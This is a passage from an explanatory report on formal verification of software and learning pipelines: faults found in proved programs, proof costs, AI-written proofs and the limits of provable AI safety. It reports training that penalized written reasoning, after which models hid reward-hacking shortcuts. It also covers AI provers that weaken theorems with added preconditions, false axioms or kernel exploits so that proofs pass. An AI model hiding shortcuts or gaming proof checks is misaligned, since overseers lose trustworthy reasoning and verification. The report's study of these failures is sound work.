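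The specification in the table fits an exact search. An approximate search would violate it even when working as intended, so its specification would have to state how many misses are acceptable, and how often. Anthropic switched to the exact operation, which is also easier to specify. TensorRight would not have caught the compiler bug, because its proofs don't cover XLA's own code. Catching it would require a proof that covers the compiler and defines both kinds of arithmetic.

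### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this reasoning to check for shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the problem. If training penalizes what the model writes there, the model may keep taking shortcuts but learn to stop mentioning them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied such a penalty.

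The run was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

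Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests a test that doubles as a specification. Change only the reasoning, and the reward (the score that training tries to raise) must stay the same. In symbols,

reward(q, c, a) = reward(q, c′, a)

for every question q, every answer a and any two pieces of reasoning c and c′. The similar error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

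Redwood Research thinks that reading the exact input to the reward function in 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the error. At a rate of 8%, the chance that 100 random episodes include no faulty one is about 1 in 4,000. But an earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it, whereas a proof would cover the rare episodes too.

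It can be very easy to prove that a reward does not depend on the model's reasoning. The proof works if the reward code receives only the question and the answer, even if a neural network that nobody understands calculates the reward. The hard part is making every training environment use that code. Redwood Research guesses that many groups built environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimates that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

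Training can also discourage open reasoning even when the specification's equation holds in every episode. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic's models sometimes do their thinking in the answer, which the reward is supposed to depend on.

### Four searches for bugs in proved software

People have also searched for bugs in programs that came with proofs. The first major search was part of a project described in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), by Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid undefined behavior, so each program should give the same output under every correct compiler. If one compiler's result differs from the rest, that compiler probably has a bug. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including the verified compiler CompCert, at some point produced wrong code without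 a warning.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues reviewed and tested three distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. All three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, had correctness proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports the 16 bugs the researchers found, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers.

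Cryptographic libraries are among the most widely used programs with proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports 13 vulnerabilities, 11 of them previously unknown, in libcrux and hpke-rs, two libraries from the company Cryspen, which the paper calls CE Labs.

The last search concerned lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a programmer had a Claude agent search lean-zip for bugs. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers completed 105,823,818 runs, with extra tools checking for memory errors. Four inputs caused crashes, which the post traces to two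 bugs.

| Software | Faults | In unproved code next to the proofs | In specifications or proofs | In checking tools or the runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Three distributed systems | 16 | 11 | 3 | 2 |
| Cryspen's libraries | 13 | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 39 faults in the table, 27 were in code that no proof covered. The proportions may not hold for verified software in general, because the people who looked for faults did not choose the programs or their search methods at random. The CompCert row omits a handful of crashes, and Kobeissi covers Cryspen's tools in a separate paper.

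### Code just outside the proof

The six faults in CompCert's unproved code were in its front end, which handles the source program before the proved passes begin. One fault affected a test of whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. The test should always succeed, but it failed because CompCert treated the numbers as unsigned and so read the bits of −1 as 4,294,967,295. Partly in response to these bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

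In the distributed systems, most of the bugs were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved protocol to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver the same packet twice. Real networks sometimes do, and a duplicate could leave the stored data inconsistent even though the proof was valid.

Several of the cryptographic faults also came from code around the proofs. One was a mismatch in byte order. Computers store a large number as several bytes, and some formats put the most significant byte first while others put it last. A program that reads the four bytes of the number 1 in the wrong order gets 16,777,216. According to Kobeissi, a bug of this kind caused decryption failures in the software that the messaging service Signal uses to protect conversations against future quantum computers. Other faults included a missing check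 that a standard requires, and a counter that could overflow and repeat a number that must be used only once.

In Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, one of the developers accepts responsibility for a bug in a fallback routine. The routine replaces a special processor instruction on machines that lack it. The developer had tested the library on modern machines, which never ran the routine. Cryspen says another bug was in an unproved wrapper around an older verified library.

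The bug in lean-zip's own code was in the part that opens archive files, which no theorem covers. An archive states how large its contents are. The agent made a 156-byte file with a stated content size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed. The standard unzip program first checks the stated size against the actual size of the file. A short specification such as "never reserve more memory than the file's size justifies" would have excluded the bug, once someone had defined "justifies" precisely.

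Ordinary tests work well at these boundaries. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that focuses on the assumptions behind a proof, and it could detect 13 of their 16 bugs automatically. A team that has proved part of a learning pipeline correct could also test the code that loads its data and parameters. Amazon's engineers found the swapped matrices of gpt-oss-20b in this kind of code.

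### Wrong specifications and axioms

The two CompCert faults outside the front end came from its definition of the PowerPC processor's instructions. One of these instructions contains a 16-bit whole number, which must be between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert's definition omitted this limit, and for a program that needed a lot of memory, the compiler produced an instruction containing −44,432. The compiler was correct according to the definition, but no such instruction exists. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it, so the mistake did not lead to a wrong result. A joint proof of the compiler and the assembler would have failed here, as one would expect from Chlipala's argument.

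A system's high-level specification can also omit a requirement. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a total, the network loses the reply, and the client asks again. The total should rise by 1, but a system that added 1 twice could still have met the specification. A person reading the specification can easily overlook a missing requirement like this.

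Kobeissi locates four faults in specification or proof code that had supposedly been verified. Three concern ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, which is meant to resist quantum computers. They are a wrong constant in the step that expands compressed numbers, a missing step that converts polynomials back to their usual form, and a false proof about turning data into bytes. The fourth is in ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures. The developers used axioms to describe how certain fast Intel instructions behave, but they specified multiplication incorrectly, so the proofs that relied on that specification are unreliable.

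Cryspen disagrees with this description of its libraries. It replied on February 12, 2026, that no one had so far found bugs "in the verified code". *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), published by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, disputes this. The two sides may partly mean different things by "verified code". A wrong constant in a specification changes what the proof establishes but not what the program computes, so the program that users run may well be correct. But if the program uses the right constant, no complete and valid proof can show that it matches the faulty specification, and users have less assurance than the word "verified" suggests.

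The two sides also argued over how Cryspen handled the reports. Symbolic Software complains that Cryspen closed its proposed fixes and blocked its account. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a post that sides firmly with Kobeissi, quotes Cryspen's co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

Kobeissi also examined the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library for comparison and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed in how well they documented the limits of their proofs and in whether they reran the proofs automatically whenever the code changed.

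### Faults in the tools

The more serious bug from the lean-zip experiment was in Lean's runtime, the unproved code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It computed this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the sum is 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. An attacker can sometimes use an overflow like this to take control of a program.

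Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug. The Lean Language Reference lists a fix in the release of April 14, 2026, which makes the runtime stop with an out-of-memory error instead. The theorem about lean-zip remained true, because it concerns the program as Lean defines it, and the runtime didn't follow that definition.

Both tool faults in the study of distributed systems were in the software that checked the proofs. In one, interrupting the check could make the tool report success for an incorrect program, so a developer would have had no reason to look further.

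Translation is another weak point. Cryspen's tool hax translates Rust programs into F*, where developers prove theorems about them. If the translation changes a program's meaning, those theorems may not hold for the Rust program. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, analyzed the tool's 35 stages and identified three classes of mismatch between the Rust and F* versions. By April 2026, Symbolic Software had documented 16 vulnerabilities in six Cryspen projects, according to its *The Verification Facade* (2026).

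Lean's checking software has also had bugs. In July, three days after the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture appeared, a user traced it to the kernel, according to Openwall (2026), a security site. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let a very short false proof of the theorem pass as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, so users who had installed version 4.32.2 to fix the July bug were still exposed. People exploited both bugs deliberately, so neither case is evidence that an honest proof has turned out to be wrong.

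### Comparisons with unproved software

Counting the faults in a proved program does not show how many it would have had without the proof. The Csmith project comes closest to a fair comparison, because Yang and colleagues looked for bugs in every compiler with the same method. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. The middle part of the compiler, which performs most optimizations, contained 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs. They found none in the corresponding part of CompCert, where the proofs apply. By early 2011, they had devoted about six years of processor time to testing CompCert's development version. It was the only compiler that they could no longer get to produce code that gave wrong results.

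This is strong evidence that the proofs prevented bugs, but they may not account for all of the difference. CompCert is smaller than GCC and LLVM and performs fewer optimizations, so its developers had fewer chances to make mistakes. They were also unusually careful. If the same team had skipped the proofs and spent the saved time on testing, CompCert might still have had few bugs.

Fonseca and colleagues similarly found no bugs in the protocols that the three teams had proved correct, whereas bug reports for comparable unproved systems did include protocol errors. This comparison is weaker, because the unproved systems had far more users to report problems and more features that could fail.

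The fuzzers found no memory errors in more than 105 million runs of lean-zip, apart from the one in the runtime. This is probably due more to Lean itself than to lean-zip's main theorem. The theorem is about decompressing files that lean-zip itself has compressed, so it doesn't apply to most fuzzed files, which are damaged archives that no compressor would produce. Lean normally prevents a program from reading outside an array, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about the program.

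The original zlib, written in C, offers a loose comparison with lean-zip. *zlib security audit by 7asecurity* (James, 2026) lists five vulnerabilities that the security company 7ASecurity reported that February. The company's *Pentest Report* rates one, an overflow in an old printing function, as high severity. Two others could reveal leftover contents of memory, one could make the program loop forever, and one involved two parts of a program using the same table at the same time. Lean's ordinary rules exclude most such errors. But professional auditors examined zlib, while one programmer and an AI agent spent a weekend on lean-zip, and the two programs don't offer the same functions.

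A search cannot show how many bugs it missed. If the 105,823,818 runs had been independent random samples, finding no memory error in the proved code would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in 35 million inputs of that kind triggers such an error. This would be reassuring about accidental failures but not about attacks, because an attacker needs only one bad input and can study the code to find it. The bug in Lean's runtime occurred only when a size was within 24 of the largest 64-bit number. A size chosen uniformly at random would fall in that range about once in 770 quadrillion attempts, but an agent that knew where such errors usually occur found the bug in a weekend.

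## What proofs cost, and what changes when AI writes them

Most software has no proof of correctness, mainly because writing one used to take far longer than writing the program. In 2026, general-purpose AI systems began to write long proofs with little help. A proof assistant's kernel checks these proofs the same way it checks proofs written by people, so the guarantee is as strong as before, provided the theorem states the right property. Checking that it does is now a larger share of the human work.

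### The price of seL4

The effort of proving software correct is usually compared with that for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware, and is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 seL4's developers announced a proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle, that its C code meets its specification. Designing and writing seL4 took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including nine spent on tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 of the 8,700 lines of C. That is about 27 lines of proof for each line of code covered.

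A second project of this kind should cost less. The developers estimated that they could build and prove another kernel in about eight person-years. microkerneldude's *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the total cost of seL4 at under $400 per line of code, excluding the one-off investment in tools. seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an earlier kernel built without proofs in similar circumstances.

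The proof also uncovered 144 bugs in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an adaptation to another processor had already revealed. Most of the 144 were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or code that nobody had updated after a change.

Changing a proved program can be expensive too, because the proof has to change with it.

| Change to seL4 | Work on the code | Work on the proof |
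|---|---|---|
| A new command that combines existing ones | One day | Less than a week |
| Interrupts and better memory management | Several months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| A new kind of single-use permission | Less than 5% of the code | About one person-year |

The single-use permission was a small change, but it broke facts that much of the proof relied on. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) describes a similar problem in proving that seL4 can keep programs from learning each other's secrets. The work took about 41 person-months, including 18.5 spent making the specification more definite and repairing the existing proofs. Such upkeep would be a serious burden for a learning pipeline, because its developers change it constantly. It would add to the extra work of the first proof, which was already substantial for Certigrad.

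### How an AI proved a compression library correct

The Lean version of zlib, called lean-zip, began as an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes how Claude, with no special training in theorem proving, did the work in four steps:

1. It wrote a readable Lean program for the zlib format.
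2. It ran the program on zlib's existing tests, which the program passed.
3. It stated the key properties as theorems and proved them.
4. It began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one.

*My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 accepted changes between February 19 and April 22. De Moura calls the human guidance "minimal" but gives no figure for hours or computing costs, so nobody can compare the total directly with seL4's. He has a stake in the result because he created Lean, but anyone can check the proof.

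In February, the main theorem, that decompression recovers the original data, covered all data smaller than one gibibyte (2³⁰ bytes). De Moura explains that the limit arose because the proof relied on a cap on the number of steps. A later version, in slides by Lean's developers, lets the user choose the maximum output size and covers all data that fits within it. Such a limit also stops a "zip bomb", a small file that expands until it fills the computer's memory.

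The theorem doesn't require the zlib format or limit the running time. A compressor that flipped every bit and a decompressor that flipped them back would satisfy it, but they could not exchange files with zlib programs. The evidence that lean-zip follows the format comes from the tests and any further theorems.

ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a smaller test by a programmer with little experience of proofs. The programmer wrote a decompressor in Lean for Zstandard, a newer compression format. Part of it builds a decoding table. Each row contains a symbol to output, a number of bits to read next, and a base number. Adding the bits to the base number gives the next row to use. Several AI models managed to prove four facts about every table the code builds:

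- The table has the right number of rows.
- Each symbol has the right number of rows.
- Every next row exists.
- For any symbol in use and any row of the table, exactly one of the symbol's rows can lead there.

This took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the quota of a $20 monthly subscription. The models first had to change some of the table-building code, because its style made proofs difficult. The decompressor was about ten times slower than the standard one. The programmer also tried to have AI prove that fast machine code was equivalent to Lean functions, but this worked only for tiny functions.

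### One specification for 1,276 translations

Writing a new specification for every program would still take a lot of human time. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* avoids this by using one specification for a whole class of tasks. The company had AI translate the 1,276 statements in a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq (the new name for Coq) into Lean. For each statement, a program produced the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. The AI had to supply a translation and a proof of that theorem.

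The method resembles checking a compiler's rewrites, where one specification, "the new program gives the same output as the old one", covers every program. But the designers had to define "the same" carefully. They count two data types as matching if values can be converted from each to the other and back without loss. This test is too weak for logical statements, because all true statements would match. If a compiler is correct, for example, "True" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". The designers therefore also require the parts of the two statements to correspond.

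The AI models translated 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Six very difficult statements held up the other 33. A person solved the six in about 15 hours, and the models then finished the rest. The models needed the work split into small pieces because over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones. In trials, models never succeeded when they had to handle more than nine dependencies at once, so the system gave them the translations already proved.

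Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, which implies a speed-up of about 350 times. Both sides of this comparison are uncertain. The estimate allows three months for writing 25,000 lines of Lean and 2.5 years for the proofs, based on a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year in earlier projects. That rate gives roughly 2.5 years for the 6,000 lines of original statements, but almost ten for the 25,000 lines of Lean. The 15 hours cover only the six hard statements and exclude the work of building the system. The speed-up therefore applies to the extra human effort for one more book of this kind once the tools exist. Ordinary software may also be harder to translate than a textbook.

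Slides by Lean's developers report a more modest speedup. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for blockchain programs. The project took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI, it would have taken an estimated five to six months, about four or five times as long. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, while Sergey supplied the new proof strategies.

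### A 93-line specification

In *Formally verified 3D CSG*, permute announced a geometry library that takes two solid shapes with surfaces made of triangles and computes the surface of their overlap. The specification is 93 lines long, the AI-written code more than 1,000, and the AI-written proof more than 60,000. That is about 60 lines of proof per line of code, twice seL4's ratio. Nobody has to read the proof, so its length matters mainly because longer proofs take more time to check and repair.

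The 93 lines define the solid that a surface encloses. They require the triangles to fit together properly and the result to enclose exactly the overlap of the two inputs. The definition leaves the surface out of the solid, which works for overlaps, but according to permute, a specification for joining two shapes would have to include it.

The program uses exact fractions, so the theorem holds without rounding error, but the fractions make the program slow. permute expects a fast version to need floating-point numbers for part of the work. The web demo once displayed shapes that seemed to have holes, and permute traced this to rounding in unproved code that converted the fractions to floating-point numbers for the graphics card. A proved gradient program that passed its results to ordinary GPU code could fail in the same way.

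### Where people still did the work

In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) report on cryptographic programs that their developers wrote without proofs in mind. The team translated them from Rust into Lean, wrote specifications, and gave some of the theorems to two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph.

The main example is a short function that decides how much one round of a cryptographic procedure may shrink its data. Suppose the data has height 10, the target height is 4, and no round may shrink it by more than 3. The function returns 3, the smaller of 10 − 4 and 3. If more data joins at height 8, the round must not shrink the data below that height, so the function returns 2.

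The team stated six theorems about this function. In February 2026, Aleph proved that the result never exceeds the cap and that it never exceeds the distance to the target. It also found that the proof about the cap didn't need one of the preconditions. The other four theorems still had no proof in May. The theorem about the target is narrower than its description in words, because its Lean statement covers only the case where no more data joins. It therefore doesn't apply to the example with height 8. A reader would have to look at the Lean statement to find this out.

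Aleph and Aristotle did well on proofs that follow a program's branches or use simple arithmetic. People had to do most of the rest:

- **Specifications.** They decided what each function should compute.
- **Loop invariants.** These are statements that remain true on every pass through a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant is that the total after k passes equals the sum of the first k entries.
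- **Algebraic identities.** Someone had to choose the right facts from Lean's library.
- **Axioms about outside code.** The team had to decide what it was reasonable to assume.

Translation required human work too. The tools could not handle one function written to work with many types of number, so the team wrote a simpler version that used only 64-bit whole numbers and proved that version correct. Klaus and colleagues say the two versions are equivalent, but the theorem covers only the simpler one. They acknowledge that two completed theorems and some informal trials are a small sample. These results don't show what newer provers can do.

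### Scores for code, proofs and specifications

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark uses "vericoding" to mean that a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the code and the proof. Three benchmarks from 2025 test different parts of this work.

| Benchmark | What the AI writes | How the benchmark judges a specification | Results in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verina, 189 problems | Code, specifications and proofs, scored separately | It tests whether the specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones | 61% for code, 51% for specifications and under 4% for proofs |
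| CLEVER, 161 problems | A specification, then code, with proofs | It requires a proof that the specification is equivalent to a hidden one | At most one problem solved from start to finish |
| Vericoding benchmark, 12,504 problems | Code and proofs | It supplies the specification, so there is nothing to judge | 27% in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny |

Verus and Dafny leave much of the proving to an SMT solver. AI scores in these languages aren't directly comparable with scores in Lean, because the problems differ. Verina checks a specification with a finite set of tests, which may miss a flaw. CLEVER requires a proof, so it may reject a good specification because the AI didn't find the proof.

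These scores are baselines and do not measure what AI can do at the end of 2026. Proof-writing in particular has improved quickly. Permute reports in *Formally verified polygon intersection* that Claude Opus 4.8 produced a two-dimensional geometry program and its proof in one attempt, whereas earlier models had needed proof strategies from a person. Klaus and colleagues cite a score of 99.4% for Aleph on PutnamBench, a collection of university mathematics competition problems. PutnamBench supplies the statements to be proved, so a high score is not evidence that an AI can write a good specification.

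### Valid proofs of the wrong theorem

De Moura writes that "a proof cannot be gamed", unlike a test suite, because it covers every input. This holds if the theorem is fixed and the kernel, the program that checks the proof, is sound. An AI that can edit the theorem, add assumptions or attack the kernel could get a proof accepted even if the software doesn't meet the specification.

The easiest way to get a proof accepted for faulty code is to weaken the specification. For example, the faulty softplus gradient is right only at x = 0. If an AI asked to prove it correct adds the precondition "x = 0", the proof succeeds and the kernel correctly accepts it. The precondition also passes the usual check that at least one input satisfies it.

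UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes how a researcher using an AI agent to formalize a paper noticed that the agent had added extra preconditions to some of the theorems. When the researcher asked for their removal, the agent tried to derive them from the paper's original conditions and occasionally got stuck. An agent trying to finish a proof may add a precondition simply because it makes the proof easier, and there was no sign that this one was trying to deceive.

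An AI can also add a false axiom, or create one by accident. For example, some Rocq files assume that the real numbers exist and have certain properties, without constructing them. An AI translating such a file could define the real numbers as an empty collection but keep the assumption that the collection contains something. This contradiction would make every translation provable, so Theorem Labs's grader checks for it, as well as for extra assumptions and altered theorems.

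The July bug in Lean's kernel showed that the checker can be attacked too. In a March 2026 talk, de Moura quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors". Training may reward a model for accepted proofs. If exploiting a flaw in the kernel gets a proof accepted, training will reinforce the exploit, whether or not anyone intended that.

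Each of these problems has a partial defense:

| Problem | Defense | What the defense can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A weakened theorem | People write or read the theorem and keep it in a file the AI can't change | A mistake that the readers overlook |
| An added axiom | Lean lists every axiom behind the theorem | A misleading definition, which is not an axiom |
| A flaw in the kernel | Independent kernels check the same proof | A flaw they share, or separate flaws that one proof exploits |
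| A specification that was weak from the start | People test it on deliberately broken programs | A kind of error that nobody thought to try |

### Testing a specification with broken programs

A programmer can test a specification by breaking the program in a way that matters, then checking whether the broken version still meets the specification. If someone proves that it does, the specification is too weak. If nobody finds a proof, the result is inconclusive until someone finds an input for which the broken program violates the specification.

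The four facts about Zstandard's decoding table fail one such test. ImperialViolet gives an example table with 16 rows, numbered from 0. Row 2 outputs the symbol B, and row 3 outputs D. Suppose a bug swaps the entire contents of these two rows. The table still has 16 rows, each symbol still has the right number of rows, and every next row still exists. For each symbol and each row, exactly one of the symbol's rows can still lead to that row, because the swap changes only the positions of the entries. All four facts therefore still hold, but a decompressor that reaches row 2 would output D where the compressor encoded B.

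The Zstandard standard includes three sample tables, which the programmer used as ordinary tests. Any one of them would catch a program that always swapped these rows, but a program that swapped them only in other tables would pass both the tests and the proof. A complete specification would require the table to equal the one that the standard's procedure produces.

A simple program can serve as that kind of specification. In his March talk, de Moura described writing a three-line program that applies a function to every item in a branching data structure, then asking an AI for a version that wouldn't run out of memory on deeply nested data. The AI produced about 70 lines of code and proof, including a theorem that the two versions always give the same result. Selsam and colleagues had earlier used this method in Certigrad to prove the fast version of backpropagation equivalent to the simple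 one. With this method, people only need to check that the simple program does what its author wanted.

Solidity, another language for blockchain programs, has no formal specification apart from its compiler, which is a large program. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes a definition of Solidity written in Lean and a public contest to find cases where it differs from the compiler. Software tests each reported difference, and an AI agent then corrects the definition or refers the case to a person. Letting an AI edit the specification saves time, but someone should review those edits as carefully as the original.

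### Will specification become the bottleneck?

De Moura expects AI to make proof practical for ordinary software and specification to become the core of engineering. He thinks writing a specification is easier than writing optimized code, and that AI can help with it. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, made a similar prediction in December 2025. He argued that invented proof steps do little harm, because the checker rejects them and the AI can try again. He also expected specifications to become the main difficulty, but thought the risk of AI mistranslating them was manageable.

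Klaus and colleagues found that AI sped up some proofs but "did not change the fundamental shape" of their work, although they expect this to shift as provers improve. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people can specify many of the properties they care about most. Even the team of experts behind seL4 ran into this difficulty. Klein and colleagues point out that its confidentiality theorem gives very little assurance about secrets that leak through the timing of operations, because their mathematical models don't include time. Proving the same theorem with less work would not address those leaks.

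The seL4 figures offer some support to both sides. The main specification took about four person-months to write, while the proof took about 20 person-years. Without the proof work, the project would have needed less than three person-years, and the specification would have been a small part of that. But people discovered what the specification should contain partly by trying to prove things about it. The first stage of the proof led to about 300 changes in the specification, along with changes to a more detailed design beneath it. Roughly half of all these changes were related to real bugs.

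The same thing happened with Certigrad. Selsam and colleagues discovered only while proving the main theorem that it needed four preconditions, all legitimate. An AI working on that proof might add the same four, or it might add a fifth that excludes the models people want to train. The kernel would accept either theorem, so someone who knows what the gradients are for has to decide whether each new precondition is acceptable. This takes much less time than writing the proof but requires some of the same understanding.

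## What correct training code shows about the trained model

A theorem about a learning pipeline is a statement about its code. A pipeline can compute the exact gradient of its loss and still produce a model that misleads people or gives dangerous advice. Such behavior may lower the loss, or the model may act differently on inputs unlike its training data. Showing that a trained model behaves well takes a separate argument, and researchers disagree about whether that argument could ever be a proof.

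### Exact gradients of the wrong loss

Suppose a company wants a model to state how confident it is in its answers, which are right 70% of the time. The model has one parameter, θ, which is the confidence it states. A suitable loss counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and averages the squared distance from θ:

0.7(1 − θ)² + 0.3θ²

The gradient is 2θ − 1.4, which is zero at the honest value, θ = 0.7. But the company trains on user ratings instead, and users prefer answers that sound certain. The loss then becomes (1 − θ)², with gradient 2θ − 2. Starting from 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.25, exact gradients give these values of θ:

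| Steps | Honest loss | Ratings loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.938 |
| 4 | 0.688 | 0.969 |

With the ratings loss, θ approaches 1, so the model's stated confidence ends up near 100% for answers that are wrong 30% of the time. Certigrad's theorem would hold for both runs. A bug that stopped updates to θ after one step would even have improved calibration, leaving the stated confidence at 0.75, close to the actual accuracy of 0.7.

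A sensible loss is not enough either. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The agents learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, they still navigated skillfully to the end. No training level had distinguished the two goals, so even perfect training code could have produced these agents.

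### What the proof is still good for

When a model misbehaves, the cause could be the code, the loss, the data or how the model generalizes. A proof rules out the code it covers. In the confidence example, the engineers could stop looking for a bug in backpropagation and examine the ratings.

Correct code also matters for judging safety methods. Suppose a team adds a penalty for dangerous advice, but a bug multiplies the penalty by zero. The model keeps giving dangerous advice, and the team may conclude that such penalties don't work. Other bugs damage a safety measure directly, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning did.

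The forum question *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?* describes a fear that "we solved alignment but we died anyways because of a race condition". In a race condition, the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, so a pipeline might read the reward before another process has subtracted the safety penalty. One reply doubted that such a bug could threaten humanity.

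Another reply, about the danger of flipping the sign of a reward, was that the correct sign is part of the specification, so a theorem prover is little more help than a whiteboard. This is true if the specification only copies the reward formula. But if it also includes an independent requirement, such as "adding dangerous advice to an answer never raises its reward", a flipped sign would make the proof fail.

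### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a three-part approach to obtaining guarantees about what an AI system does in the world. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

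Suppose an AI controls the heater in a chemical store that must never be hotter than 50 °C.

- **World model:** in one minute, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees if the heater is on, and doesn't rise if it is off.
- **Safety specification:** the temperature never exceeds 50 degrees.
- **Verifier:** it lets the AI turn the heater on for the next minute only if the temperature is 48 degrees or less.

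If the store starts at 50 degrees or below, it never goes above 50. A minute with the heater on starts at 48 or below and ends at 50 or below, and the temperature doesn't rise in a minute with the heater off. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks its decisions, not its weights.

Dalrymple and colleagues give examples of the approach that vary widely in ambition. One is translating C programs into Rust, where the specification is mostly that the two programs are equivalent. Another is household robots that must not harm anyone. Their scale of possible specifications ends with one that encodes everything humans might want in every context.

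### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but not a short circuit or a failed landing. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

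The threats that worry people most, such as an AI helping someone make a new virus, are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects precisely would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

A commenter called this a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A specification for that could be a list of forbidden sequences, which wouldn't require simulating bodies. But Dickson also quotes their more ambitious proposal, to keep the risk from any sequence below a set limit. A list can't guarantee that, because it may omit a dangerous sequence.

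Steve Omohundro, who had proposed provably safe systems with Max Tegmark, replied in the comments that physicists already know the laws behind everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and other systems. He argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because people can design provably safe ones. He also cited forecasts that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, which turned out to be right.

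Better theorem proving doesn't make a world model accurate, however. One commenter replied that engineers' approximations each suit a particular problem and depend on experiments, so they don't form an unbroken chain from basic physics to everyday objects. Another gave an example involving only software, in which a program might send ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and trigger a bug that nobody knows about. Proving that this can't happen would require a model of every server the program might reach, including its unknown bugs.

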